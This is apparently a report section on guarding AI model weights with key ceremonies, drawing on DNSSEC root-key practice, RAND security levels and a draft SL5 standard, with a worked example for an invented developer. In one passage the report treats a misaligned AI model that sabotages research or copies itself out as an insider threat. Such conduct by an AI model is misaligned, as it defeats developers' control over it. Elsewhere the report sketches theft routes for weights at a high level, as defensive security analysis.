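Official American standards are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the standards agency NIST published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers threats, gaps and basic recommendations. A legal briefing, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), traces the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Several groups are writing such standards. A workshop agenda published by NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for Level 3 and a framework from CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards.

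RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data centre for running models at Level 5, with one-way links called data diodes, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs for the most important components. RAND believes that developers could build it with existing technology, but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, because its software is fixed and few people can get in. Fixed software would at least make attestation simpler, since the list of approved programs would rarely change.

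### Two people for every operation on the weights

Of these documents, the SL5 draft is the most specific about keys. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to a billion dollars. They propose keeping the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks, each in a single building, that run only software the developer has tested and signed. People can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

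The draft requires two authorised people to approve sensitive commands. Developers decide which commands are sensitive, but Thiergart and colleagues emphasise those that involve the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of five internal clearances. Developers can enforce two-person approval by splitting a secret between people, as PTI does with its backup, or by using software that waits for several approvals, as AWS does. The accelerators must also store their keys in a separate secure component that the host computer can't read.

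A threshold of two people is low compared with PTI's seven people in four roles. At the 5% rate of dishonesty given in PTI's practice statement, the chance that two particular people are both dishonest is 1 in 400. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and give this as a reason for requiring a second person. They leave open whether a company's vetting could ever be enough against an adversary of this kind.

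The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which slows an intruder even if every other defense, such as passwords and alarms, has failed. For example, copying a two-terabyte model over a connection that carries one megabyte per second would take 23 days, even if the intruder had the whole connection. These figures are only an illustration, as the task force hasn't settled on a limit.

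But the limit does not protect the keys, because a 32-byte data key would get through the same connection in a fraction of a second. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to move large files between enclaves on encrypted disks, and a thief who stole one of those disks on the way would already have the two terabytes and need only the key. The security of the weights in transit therefore depends entirely on the key, much as the security of PTI's backups did when staff carried them between its two sites.

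Some of the physical rules resemble PTI's. Nobody may be alone in the protected areas, and visitors need an escort. Each network link between sites has two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But the draft bans cameras and microphones from the protected areas, so a developer couldn't film a ceremony there as PTI does. The developer's own head of security or a site security manager certifies that the building meets the standard, whereas PTI and certificate authorities need an outside auditor. The task force questions whether this self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

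Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI model, one that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, as a kind of insider. The designers of the older ceremonies never had to consider this threat. This version of the draft has no measures specifically against such a model, although limits on bandwidth and on unapproved code would also restrict it.

### Who holds the keys

The contributors whom Thiergart and colleagues thank include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, Dane Stuckey, who has the top security job at OpenAI, and Vijay Bolina, who used to have that job at Google DeepMind. The list carries a disclaimer that it doesn't imply endorsement, and it isn't evidence that their companies already require two people to approve the use of a weight-decryption key. The draft also doesn't identify who holds such keys at any developer, how many holders must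 agree, or whether any holder works for another organization.

AI companies may have good reasons for discretion. RAND accepted in 2024 that they have security information they can't responsibly share, but it also worried about leaving everything to them, because one security team's peculiar view of the risks could affect people far beyond the company. Earlier key operators differed in how much they revealed. In 1997 VeriSign forbade the holders of its key shares to tell anyone about their role, while IANA's website lists every Crypto Officer and Recovery Key Share Holder by name.

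Keeping the holders' names secret doesn't protect the office systems they work with. Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's account, and DigiNotar's intruder reached the certificate servers through the office network. If a developer's staff approve the release of keys, or changes to the list of approved software, by clicking a button in an ordinary office program, an intruder in the office systems might be able to approve them too.

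## Which ceremony practices fit a weight-decryption key

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed a key ceremony for AI models. Engineers who write about encrypting weights often begin after the stage where a ceremony would take place. *CryptoTensors* (2025), for example, describes a file format for distributing models with encrypted weights. It considers an attacker who has the whole file but not the keys. It assumes that the service giving out the keys is trustworthy and leaves protecting that service out of scope. A developer who adopted the format would still have to decide who creates the keys and who can change the rules for releasing them.

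*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) comes closer. It discusses "shared model governance", in which nobody can train or run a model unless several parties agree. One method gives each party a different part of the weights. Another encrypts the model so that reading its results requires a private key from every party. This might suit investors who share the cost of a model and each have conditions for its use. But the parties would have to take part in every use, whereas the DNS root needs three Crypto Officers only at key ceremonies, not each time somebody looks up a website.

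Any judgement about ceremonies for weights, including those below, is mostly inferred from experience with other keys. This inference is risky because weights differ from a root key in ways that affect nearly every practice. Nobody can revoke weights, they stay decrypted in memory while a model runs, and developers load them constantly.

### Theft without a remedy

The damage from a stolen signing key depends on how long the theft goes unnoticed. DigiNotar's false Google certificate existed for more than three weeks before large-scale use began, so finding and revoking it in that time would have spared most of the victims.

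Discovering a theft doesn't take a complete, readable copy of the weights away from the thief. RAND cites the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024 as examples. The developer can still learn which employee or program was responsible and protect the next model better. The stolen model may also lose commercial value over time, but if it can help someone make a weapon, it remains dangerous after a better model comes out.

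Detecting a theft early can help while the thief is still copying the weights. RAND suggests limiting a server on which researchers run their own code to 400 kilobytes of output an hour. A two-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight would shrink to 125 gigabytes if a thief kept only 4 bits of each weight and took only a quarter of the weights, which RAND warns could be enough to be dangerous. Copying that much would still take about 36 years. The limit would not stop a thief from copying the 32-byte data key. If the thief already has the encrypted file, there is no time to detect the theft, so controls on the key have to prevent misuse rather than record it.

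### Decrypted weights in thousands of machines

The KSK stays inside an HSM during signing, but model weights have to be readable inside the accelerators that compute with them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the component that stores keys. They also want weights to stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, so that the host computer never holds them in readable form.

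Developers can't yet count on confidential computing everywhere. According to elsiejang1's essay *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA in three companies' clouds, and Google's chips did not support confidential computing when the essay appeared. The essay concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre where they run. Even if a developer creates its wrapping key flawlessly, it could still release a data key to a machine that exposes that data key.

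In 2024 RAND recommended developing devices like HSMs for machine learning, which would let people run a model while its weights stay sealed inside. With such devices, guarding weights would be much more like guarding a root key. Without them, a ceremony affects only a few of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists, mainly those that involve insiders who control keys, substituted HSMs or unauthorised changes to the rules. It doesn't protect against a bug in the software that serves the model, or against a customer who trains an imitation on the model's answers. RAND also notes that different kinds of attack are often independent routes to the weights, so strength against one doesn't make up for weakness against another.

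### Two hundred thousand approvals a day

A developer with 10,000 busy servers might need 200,000 data keys a day. If each release took one minute to approve, one person would need 139 days of nonstop work to approve a single day's requests.

People also need access to model weights more often than to the KSK. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that so many teams work on a large model that many people have access to its weights. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. For its Level 3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Some of the experts it interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

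Some operations are rare enough for a ceremony, though. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights, such as one made when the developer sets up a new data centre. Creating the top wrapping key is rarer still, as is opening an archived model that nobody has run for a year.

### Signing the release rules

For models in constant use, the most promising approach is to hold ceremonies to approve the rules that the HSMs apply. The developer creates a separate signing key and keeps its private half in an offline HSM, which can use it only when a threshold number of holders take part. The online HSMs that hold the wrapping key receive only the public half. At a ceremony, the holders sign a list of software that may receive data keys. The online HSMs then release a data key only if the server's attestation matches a list with a valid signature.

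This turns part of the problem back into a signing problem, which ceremonies handle well. The signing key can stay offline between meetings. A forged list is useless until someone presents it to an online HSM, which can record the attempt. If the holders approve the wrong list, they can replace it, although that won't recover any weights already stolen.

The components of this scheme are already in the standards. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to test and sign all code before it runs in a Weight Enclave, and to keep tamper-evident logs of attestation. At Level 4, RAND calls for protected machines to run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. Using a ceremony to connect these requirements is this report's inference, and nobody seems to have tried it in public.

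The signed rules should restrict more than the software. If they only listed digests, an attacker could buy a genuine accelerator, run the approved software on it and attack the chip without time pressure.

| Entry in the signed rules | What it would block |
|---|---|
| Digests of approved programs | A program written to display the data key |
| Identity keys of the developer's own chips | A genuine chip in a thief's laboratory |
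| Firmware versions | A server with a known flaw |
| Models each program may load | A test program that asks for the most capable model |
| Maximum releases per day | A sudden flood of requests |
| Version number and expiry date | An old list that still approves faulty software |

The online HSMs have to enforce every entry on the list themselves. If an ordinary server checks the list and then requests the key from an HSM, an intruder who takes over that server can skip the check.

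Software changes are the main practical difficulty, because a developer can't gather people from several countries for every weekly update. One solution is to use two keys, as the DNS root does. The ceremony key certifies a working key for three months, and two employees use the working key to approve weekly updates within limits set at the ceremony. But DigiNotar's false Google certificate was signed with a working key, and one bad approval is enough to lose the weights. RAND proposes waiting at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that handles weights and approving it, which would help by giving colleagues time to object.

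Where possible, a better solution is to make fewer changes. The developer could put all the code that touches readable weights into a small program and update it four times a year. Features that change weekly would go into other programs, which handle only the model's inputs and outputs. This would slow improvements to the code that does the computing, because engineers change it constantly and it has to read the weights. A developer might accept slower improvements for its most dangerous model but not for the others.

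### Approvals made in advance

A developer could sign its rules for three months at a time, as PTI does with key sets, but an approval signed in January could still be valid after someone finds a flaw in the approved program in February. PTI accepts a similar risk, since a thief with a stolen ZSK can use an old key set until its signature expires, but for weights even one day could be too long.

Removing a program should therefore need fewer people than adding one. Two employees on call could make the HSMs stop releasing keys to it, while only a full ceremony could restore its access. Malicious employees could abuse this to shut down the service, but not to obtain the weights. A company that depends on its models for income might dislike this, but RAND's Level 5 explicitly puts security well ahead of availability.

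If the holders miss a meeting and the rules expire, servers that restart can't load the model. A developer would need each set of rules to overlap with the next, as PTI's signatures do, and should decide how to handle a missed ceremony before anyone is under pressure to bypass the HSMs.

Signed rules still leave the developer with several risks. The holders may approve a harmful program because they can't tell from a digest what the program does. Two teams can compile the reviewed source code separately and confirm that they get the same digest, but the reviewers still have to notice any code that leaks the weights. An administrator who can replace the HSM's firmware can make it ignore the rules, unless the developer restricts firmware changes as strictly as use of the signing key. Anyone who steals a chip manufacturer's secrets may be able to forge attestations. The rules also don't protect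 any copy of the weights made before the developer encrypted them.

### Creating the key offline

Witnesses at the creation of a key make it hard for an insider to secretly copy it. This works for a top wrapping key as well as a root key, because a wrapping key is also small, rarely created and able to stay inside HSMs for its whole life. Unlike a root key, though, a wrapping key then has to move to the developer's online HSMs, so its safety soon depends on those HSMs as well as on the ceremony.

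A ceremony makes sense for the key to archived weights and copies in transit, even if each server encrypts its own copy under a different key. RAND's Level 4 calls for each protected machine to generate the key for its own copy of the weights and never release it, so the machines serving the model share no key that a ceremony could create. But the weights still have to reach each machine, and an archive has to outlast the machines.

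Timing also matters more than it does for a root key. An HSM creates a root key in secret, while training produces weights across thousands of accelerators and saves many checkpoints. If the developer holds its ceremony after training, months of unencrypted checkpoints may already be on ordinary disks. The developer should therefore create the wrapping key before saving the first checkpoint.

### Scripts and the charge of theatre

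Written steps protect against mistakes, which can easily lead to the loss of a wrapping key. According to APNIC, the usual rule in a root ceremony is to stop if participants can't establish that the HSM is in the state they expect. PTI can stop because it has weeks in reserve. A developer whose new model launches that evening will find stopping harder, so it should hold the ceremony well before the launch.

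The best-known complaint about ceremonies is that they are mostly for show. In July 2010, a month after ICANN generated the first KSK, Hoffman (2010), then director of an industry group called the VPN Consortium, wrote on a cryptography mailing list that the ceremonies were "just as much security theater" as other things the list mocked. He was replying to Thierry Moreau, who had complained that only tamper-evident packaging had protected the key material on its way between the two sites, and who wanted a group of couriers with its own threshold. Hoffman compared this objection to criticising the colour of the curtains in the theatre, but he didn't explain why he thought the ceremonies were for show.

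Some participants accept the comparison with theatre but not the conclusion drawn from it. In *A Theatrical Plot and a Secret Key*, Martinez Cagnazzo (2023) says serving as a Crypto Officer "borders on the theatrical", but that the HSM can't work without the community's representatives. An Internet Society article also says the ceremony makes the key harder to use and serves as an audit.

Hoffman's charge would have more force against an AI developer. A filmed ceremony for a wrapping key would be theatre if any administrator could obtain the data key afterwards. A fair test is whether skipping the ceremony would block anything, such as the HSMs accepting new software. If the servers would run as before, the ceremony is not a real control, even with many witnesses.

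Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If they are right, a ceremony won't change the outcome against such a state. It could still stop an employee bribed by a less capable attacker, or an honest employee about to make a serious mistake.

### One role per person

Under the practice statement that Ljunggren and colleagues first drafted, nobody may hold two trusted roles, and auditors may not help control the key. These rules stop any one person from gaining enough power to act alone, and they apply to weights with little change. The engineer who writes the serving software shouldn't also approve it, and neither the writer nor the approver should administer the HSMs.

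Separating duties takes a lot of people, however. PTI needs at least 35 for a key it uses four times a year, while RAND wants fewer people to have access to the weights. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because people who can only approve a list, or only open a safe, have no access to the weights. But an attacker could still bribe or threaten any of them.

The screening would also be more intrusive than PTI's. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to rescreen people with the highest clearance every 13 months, whereas PTI does so every five years, and to restrict what they do after leaving the company. The NIST guidance that their draft builds on suggests rotating the pairs who approve sensitive actions, to reduce the risk that two people collude. A developer with only three qualified people would have few pairs to rotate.

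Separating roles does not protect against a chief executive who can give orders to everyone involved, so PTI gave some of the power to outsiders.

### Custodians from outside the company

ICANN needed outsiders because it was asking the whole internet to trust its key. An AI developer guarding its own property has a less obvious need for them, but the public has an interest in how the company guards a model that could harm other people if stolen, for example by helping someone attack a power grid. Outsiders might also stop managers from secretly sending a copy to a favoured customer or government, or from weakening the release rules to meet a deadline.

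They could do this only at the points they control. Managers who already have the model running on thousands of servers don't need a custodian's permission to use it, and may be able to copy it from those servers.

Companies have good reasons to hesitate about outside custodians. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the ideas behind a model. RAND's Level 3 bars third-party services from access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would require a continuous escort for anyone without the highest clearance, so an outside custodian would need either that clearance or an escort from the people they were meant to check.

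Custodians don't need to see the weights. The root's volunteers never handle the key material either, according to a Crypto Officer writing for APNIC. But they can see what the KSK is signing, because key sets are public. A custodian who sees only a digest of secret software can't judge what they are approving. The developer could let a few custodians read the code, or ask them to certify only that two independent reviews took place. The second option protects trade secrets better but gives custodians far fewer grounds to refuse.

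Legal pressure is a problem whether or not outsiders are involved. The same Crypto Officer worries that both of PTI's sites are in the United States, where the government could keep foreign volunteers out, and asks whether ICANN should have facilities elsewhere, perhaps near its offices in Geneva or Singapore. In a CircleID commentary from around the time of the first signatures, one writer complained that American influence pervaded the whole design, but doubted that a more open discussion would have produced a serious alternative.

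The dilemma is worse for weights because a government that regards a model as a national security asset would probably object to foreign custodians. If all the custodians live in one country, its courts can compel them along with the company. A threshold that requires both employees and outsiders, like the one Kletnieks suggested for the root in 2010, makes secret pressure harder because more people have to keep quiet, but it can't void an openly issued court order.

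Sending keys by courier would be too slow for a security update needed the same night, though it was quick enough for signatures with a quarterly deadline when Martinez Cagnazzo and other officers did it during the pandemic. Custodians could instead approve remotely with hardware tokens, as AWS's operators do, but each would then see only their own screen.

Outside custodians therefore seem worthwhile for a few slow decisions, such as opening an archived model, replacing the rule-signing key or changing the threshold. Requiring their approval for weekly updates would be a nuisance, and they would probably start approving the updates without checking them.

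### Second sites and recovery shares

A key kept in only one building can be lost in a fire. PTI's second site and its share holders guard against this, and a developer has the same reason to want both. However, a thief could also use any recovery route, and RAND's Level 5 includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out alternative access and systems for retrieving keys.

Which risk is worse depends on what the developer would lose. RAND cites a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If having no recovery route adds one percentage point to the chance of losing such a model for good, the expected cost is $2 million. If a theft would do $20 billion of harm, recovery shares that raised the chance of theft by 1 in 10,000 would add as much expected cost as they removed. These figures are only illustrative, and a developer can rarely estimate such small probabilities.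 But they show why RAND might prefer to lose a model rather than risk its theft. Losing the KSK would be different, since it could disrupt name lookups for a large part of the internet.

The two policies can also apply to different copies of the weights. A server that loses the key to its own copy can load another copy, so only the archive's key needs a recovery route.

Shares of the archive key are more dangerous than PTI's, however, because PTI keeps its encrypted backups in a safe, while an encrypted checkpoint may exist on many disks. A thief could have copied one years earlier without causing much concern, and would then need only the shares to decrypt it. The developer should combine the shares only inside an HSM at a ceremony, and split the archive key so that the holders' shares are useless without a component that never leaves the site. The second site also needs a copy of that component,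 or a fire at the first could make the key unrecoverable.

### What an auditor could check

PTI's auditors check whether rules were broken between ceremonies, when no volunteers are watching. A developer needs such audits more than PTI does, because the developer's HSMs are in use all day. Secrecy is a weak reason to refuse an audit, because RAND already expects an accredited outside firm to test a developer's defences at Level 2. At Level 3, RAND wants the outside team that tests the system by attacking it to have the system's design, its source code and employees' credentials.

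The HSMs would release too many data keys for random sampling to be a useful audit, though sampling suits a safe that people open a few times a year. At 200,000 releases a day, the HSMs would release 73 million keys in a year. If an auditor examined 1,000 of them at random, the chance of including one particular improper release would be 1 in 73,000.

Auditors could instead check that a machine compares every key release with a separate record of servers starting up and loading models. A release without a matching server would raise an alarm. DigiNotar discovered its false certificates with a test of this kind. Auditors would confirm that the comparison runs, that somebody responds to its alarms, and that the people who could misuse the keys can't edit either record. To prevent such edits, RAND suggests sending logs through one-way links to a separate network.

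An audit also needs rules that the company can't quietly loosen. Under PTI's practice statement, a committee from PTI and ICANN alone decides whether a change is important enough to announce in advance. That is tolerable for the root because anyone can compare editions of the statement. If a developer keeps its rules secret, the public may not learn that they are weak even when an auditor certifies that the developer followed them. An outside standard would help, and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues could become one if it replaced self-certification.

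### Publishing the rules but not the room

PTI publishes scripts, logs and film, and has streamed its ceremonies on YouTube since 2018, according to APNIC. Publication makes a cover-up harder. Anyone can also verify the root ceremony's output, because the signatures made in the room appear in the DNS. Outsiders have no such check on a wrapping key, and a film of its creation would not show them whether the HSMs that hold it are releasing data keys to a thief.

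Publishing also helps attackers. At Level 4, RAND wants developers to treat details of the system protecting the weights as sensitive, and at Level 5 it wants them to protect executives and people who handle sensitive material. With a public list of custodians, a hostile state would know whom to follow. Even PTI added a plastic shield after one ceremony to stop people in the room from inspecting the contacts of an SD card.

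On the other hand, RAND argues that policymakers and others need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security. A company that publishes nothing asks for the kind of trust that ICANN decided it couldn't ask for. A state with a thousand skilled people can probably discover who runs a company's HSMs anyway, so secrecy may hide more from the public than from the most dangerous attackers.

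The developer could reasonably publish the threshold, the number of outsiders, the kinds of decision that need a ceremony, and the auditor's opinion with any exceptions, while keeping the floor plan, the names and the software private. It could also publish a digest of each set of signed rules on the day of the ceremony, after adding a random number to the rules so that nobody can confirm a guess about their contents. If a regulator later asked to see the rules, it could use the digest to check whether the developer had altered them.

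A developer could film the signing of release rules and give the footage to the auditor. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras wherever anyone processes or stores protected information, but signing release rules requires no weights, so it could happen in a separate room. It is unclear whether their draft would allow a camera there, because it protects secrets as well as models, and the rule-signing key might count as a secret.

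### Destroying keys and machines

PTI erases a retired KSK and destroys old HSMs so that nobody can forge signatures with a key that some resolver still trusts. Destroying a weight-decryption key can do more, because it makes every remaining encrypted copy of the weights unreadable, including backups that staff have forgotten and disks that a thief took without the key. Finding and wiping all those copies would be much harder.

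The witnesses can confirm only that staff destroyed the HSM in front of them. Apple's blender had the same limitation. The problem is worse for data keys, because thousands of servers may have held the same key in memory, and somebody could have copied it from any of them. Destroying the key also doesn't protect weights that a thief has already decrypted.

A developer may have good reasons to keep an old model, such as research or a lawsuit. It can encrypt one archived copy with a new data key, create that data key's wrapping key at a ceremony, and destroy the keys that the servers used. Someone who copied a server's data key could still decrypt an old copy encrypted with that key, but not the archived copy.

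An accelerator's identity key may last as long as the chip, so the developer has to remove it from the signed rules before selling or scrapping the machine. Otherwise the HSMs would still accept the chip after a buyer takes it.

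## A worked ceremony for one encrypted model

This example uses an invented developer and illustrative numbers. The developer is about to train a model with a two-terabyte checkpoint and plans to run it on 400 servers at two sites. Each server will load the model about five times a day. The developer creates the keys before training starts so that it never has to save an unencrypted checkpoint.

### Four keys

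Each site has a vault and a data hall. The vault holds two offline HSMs, which stay switched off in a safe between ceremonies. The data hall holds two online HSMs, which answer requests from servers all day.

| Key | Purpose | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | Encrypts the checkpoint | Wrapped, beside the checkpoint; readable in a server's memory during loading |
| Wrapping key | Encrypts the data key | All eight HSMs |
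| Rule-signing key | Signs the list of software that may receive the data key | The four offline HSMs; the online ones have only the public half |
| Backup key | Encrypts the backups of the wrapping key and the rule-signing key | The offline HSMs, and seven shares |

Three of seven officers must present their credentials to start an offline HSM. An online HSM also needs three officers before it accepts new firmware or a different rule-signing key, but it can use the wrapping key without them, even after a power cut. Three officers could use an offline HSM to decrypt the data key directly. That adds little risk, since the same three could sign a list approving a program that displays the data key.

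### Who fills each role

| Role | People | Outsiders | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 7 | 5 | A credential in each site's safe |
| Share holder | 7 | 4 | A share of the backup key |
| Ceremony Administrator | 2 | 0 | The script and the guard keys |
| Internal Witness | 4 | 0 | Entry to the safe room, with an administrator |
| Safe Security Controller | 8 | 0 | The combination to one safe |
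| System Administrator | 2 | 0 | Doors, alarms and cameras |
| Release approver | 6 | 0 | A token for signing weekly updates |

That makes 36 people, nine of them from outside the company, plus an outside auditor who attends but controls nothing. The outsiders might come from universities, an insurer and a standards body, with no two from the same organisation. PTI can manage with two Internal Witnesses on staff, but IANA requires two at every ceremony that uses an HSM, so one illness would stop the work.

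The two employees among the officers can't reach the threshold of three without an outsider. Three outsiders could reach it alone, but they would still need staff to open the doors and safes. The threshold of five share holders means that every recovery needs at least two outsiders and one employee.

### Creating the keys

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A month ahead, staff test the new HSMs, seal them in numbered bags and lock them in the safe | Test record, with serial numbers the manufacturer sent separately |
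| 2 | Participants sign in, and a witness writes down the time on the wall clock | Attendance sheet and film |
| 3 | Controllers open the safes, and the administrator reads out every bag and serial number | Safe logs and initialled numbers |
| 4 | The administrator starts an offline laptop, confirms that it has no network connection and checks its programs against a list of digests | Laptop log, with every program marked OK |
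| 5 | The first offline HSM creates seven credentials, and each officer tests one | HSM log and seven signatures |
| 6 | The HSM generates the backup key and splits it, and each holder seals a share in a bag | Bag numbers and signed receipts |
| 7 | The HSM generates the wrapping key | A short check value, which identifies the key without revealing it |
| 8 | The HSM generates the rule-signing key, and the administrator asks if anyone objects | Printed digests of the public half, which participants take home |
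| 9 | The HSM writes encrypted backups to four smartcards, two for each site | Card and bag numbers |
| 10 | Staff restore a backup to the second offline HSM, which decrypts a dummy data key wrapped by the first | Matching digests of the dummy key |
| 11 | Staff load the online HSMs with the wrapping key and the public half of the rule-signing key | Check value and digest from each HSM |
| 12 | Officers sign a list approving one test program, and staff try it on the online HSMs with an unsigned copy | One acceptance and one refusal in each log |
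| 13 | Staff switch off the offline HSMs, reseal everything and lock the safes | New bag numbers and safe logs |
| 14 | Witnesses sign the script, with a separate form for each departure from it | Two sealed sets of records, stored apart |
| 15 | Couriers take the backups to the second site, where staff and officers set up the other four HSMs | Couriers' initials and a second script |

A real script would be much longer. NSRC's *ABC DNSSEC Key Ceremony Scripts*, a sample from an organisation that trains network engineers, takes 82 steps to create a zone's keys on smartcards. It includes the question in step 8 and the printouts that let participants check later that the operator put the same key into service. The sample has two sets of records, each containing the film, the witness's script, the computer's output and two signed statements. One set stays on site, and the witness puts the other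 in a bank deposit box.

The second site's HSMs need the backup key before they can read the backups. So that the share holders don't have to travel twice, the first HSM also splits the backup key into two temporary halves. Two couriers carry one half each, and a third carries the smartcards. IANA allows temporary shares provided no courier can reassemble the key alone and staff destroy the shares before the key enters service. It also advises couriers not to travel together.

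PTI generated KSK-2024 nearly three months before the import at its second site, which IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024) describes. The developer doesn't need to wait that long and could import its key at its second site the same week. Until then, it should not encrypt anything it wants to keep.

Problems at this stage are easy to fix. CCAT tells its operators that once the root has signed the intermediate, they must either keep the root certificate or wipe both devices and start the whole ceremony again. The developer can also start again until it encrypts its first checkpoint. After that, wiping every HSM and backup would destroy the model.

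### Hours and equipment

Under IANA's staffing table, an operator needs 20 people to set up its first HSM and recovery shares: six staff, seven officers and seven share holders. With temporary shares, the second site needs only the 13 staff and officers. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024), the agenda for introducing new HSMs and generating KSK-2024, is the best guide to the length of the day. It runs from check-in at 9 a.m. to the end of the debrief at 5:15 p.m. The name of the key generation log suggests that PTI ran the program three and a half hours after the scheduled start.

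Creating the developer's keys would take about 290 person-hours, counting an auditor at each site. A quarterly signing needs six staff, three officers and an auditor. On IANA's usual timetable, each person spends five and a half hours in the building, for a total of 55 person-hours. But by Filip's figures, ceremony 45, which included several extra jobs, took 84 person-hours for the ceremony alone. The developer can therefore expect its four signings a year to take 220 to 340 person-hours. That excludes travel, rehearsals and code review, which would probably take much longer.

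The equipment is modest compared with 400 AI servers. The developer needs eight HSMs, four safes (two with deposit boxes), two laptops with spares, smartcards, cameras and many plastic bags. The offline HSMs can be small, since PTI's new ones are USB models, according to ICANN (2024). Building two secure rooms would cost more than the equipment. The HSMs also need replacing from time to time. IANA notes that PTI's contain a battery that staff can't change on site.

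### The March ceremony

The developer's first-quarter list is valid from 1 January to 30 April, and the second-quarter list takes over on 1 April. On 10 March, three officers meet to sign the second list. It contains the digests of two versions of the serving program, the identity keys of the chips in the 400 servers, their permitted firmware, the name of the model, and a limit of 3,000 key releases a day. It also names the six release approvers and limits what they may change.

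A week earlier, the officers received the draft list with every change since the last one marked. Two teams had compiled the reviewed source code separately and got the same digests. One of the outside officers is a programmer who has read the code that handles the weights. The other two officers rely on the reviews, so they can refuse if a review is missing but are unlikely to notice a subtle leak.

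In the vault, a member of each review team reads out the digests while the officers compare them with the screen. The officers activate an offline HSM, which signs the list, and the administrator copies the signed file to a flash drive. After the usual resealing, staff take the drive to the online HSMs. Each HSM checks the signature and confirms that the list's version number is higher than the previous one. The developer publishes a digest of the list, disguised with a random number, and the auditor keeps the film.

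### A server restarts at night

A server restarts at night after a power fault. It starts the approved program and sends the wrapped data key to an online HSM, along with a fresh attestation. The HSM confirms that the program, firmware and chip are on the signed list and that it has released fewer keys than the daily limit. It then releases the data key to that server and records the request.

The server then decrypts the checkpoint, which takes about 17 minutes at two gigabytes a second. Meanwhile, a monitoring program matches the HSM's record with a separate record of the restart. This process happens about 2,000 times a day without any officer or approver doing anything.

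If an engineer had started a debugging version of the program on that server, the HSM would have found no matching digest and refused. The engineer would have had to debug with a dummy model or ask the approvers to add the program.

### An officer resigns

As ordinary administration, the ceremony is most useful when an officer resigns. Six officers remain and any three can act, so the replacement isn't urgent. The resigning officer has no credential at home, only a key to a deposit box, and staff will change that lock. Under IANA's table, a replacement requires five people: an administrator, a witness, the controller of the credentials safe, and the old and new officers. The developer can replace the officer at the next quarterly ceremony and change the box at the other site three months later. It should replace an outsider with another outsider, or employees could eventually reach the threshold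 of three on their own.

A share holder who dies is a harder case, because the share is kept somewhere private. In ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), Kim Davies, the head of IANA, described the search for Dan Kaminsky's share. IANA had no emergency contact and identified his relatives from press interviews. They were willing to help but didn't know where the share was. The search led to a bank in New York, but settling the estate and getting access took many months. Family members then flew there and had the deposit box drilled. The share was still in its sealed bag from 2010. The developer can avoid most of this by having each holder leave the name of the bank with a lawyer.

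### A safe jams on the day

Suppose the credentials safe won't open on 10 March. The ceremony creates this obstacle, since a developer that approved software in an office wouldn't need the safe. But nothing stops working, because the current list is valid for another 51 days.

The developer can wait for a locksmith or move to the other site. PTI's experience in February 2020 suggests allowing for delays. In *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies scheduled the repair for a Friday and hoped to hold the ceremony on Saturday, but work on the safe was still going on that day. Moving is easier for the developer than it was for PTI because the developer's officers have credentials at both sites. However, this also lets three dishonest officers act at whichever site has the weaker staff.

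### A deployment is needed on a Saturday

The ceremony slows this down, and how much depends on the change. If a new version of the serving program only fixes a bug, two release approvers can sign it from home with their tokens. The online HSMs enforce a 24-hour wait, so the developer can deploy it on Sunday.

If the fault is dangerous, two employees on call can remove the old version immediately. Servers already running it keep the weights in memory, so staff must shut them down too. The servers can restart with the previous version, which is why the March list contained two versions. If both versions have the fault, the model stays offline until Sunday.

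A change outside the approvers' limits, such as a new type of chip, has to wait for the officers. PTI can hold an emergency ceremony at 48 hours' notice, which here would mean Monday at the earliest. A company losing money by the hour will be tempted to load new firmware that ignores the list, but that also requires three officers. Using an employee's unencrypted copy of the weights would be much easier, so the developer must make sure no such copy exists.

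### An administrator's account is stolen

In many companies, an intruder who took over the server administrator's account could steal the model. The ceremony makes this much harder. The intruder can copy the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped data key, but the online HSMs won't release the key to the intruder's computer. The account can't add a program to the list of approved programs, because that requires two approvers or three officers. The intruder can start the approved program on an approved server and get answers from the model, which may be valuable, but can't get its weights this way.

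This protection has gaps. The intruder might add a leak to the source code that the reviewers miss. They might also delete every copy of the encrypted checkpoint they can reach. The ceremony protects only the keys, and the wrapping key is useless without the checkpoint, so the developer needs another copy offline.

### An intruder reads weights from a running server

The ceremony had no effect on this theft. The server was genuine, its program was on the list, and the HSM released the data key correctly. The intruder then used a flaw in the program to read the weights from memory. The records show one normal request among the day's 2,000.

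Limits on outgoing data might stop the copying, and better code might have prevented it. Once staff find the flaw, they can remove the program from the list so that other servers don't load the model with it. They can also use the logs to identify which servers were exposed.

### The developer destroys the model

The ceremony helps here, provided the wrapping key protects only this model. If the key also protected other models, the developer would have to find and erase every copy of this model's wrapped data key instead.

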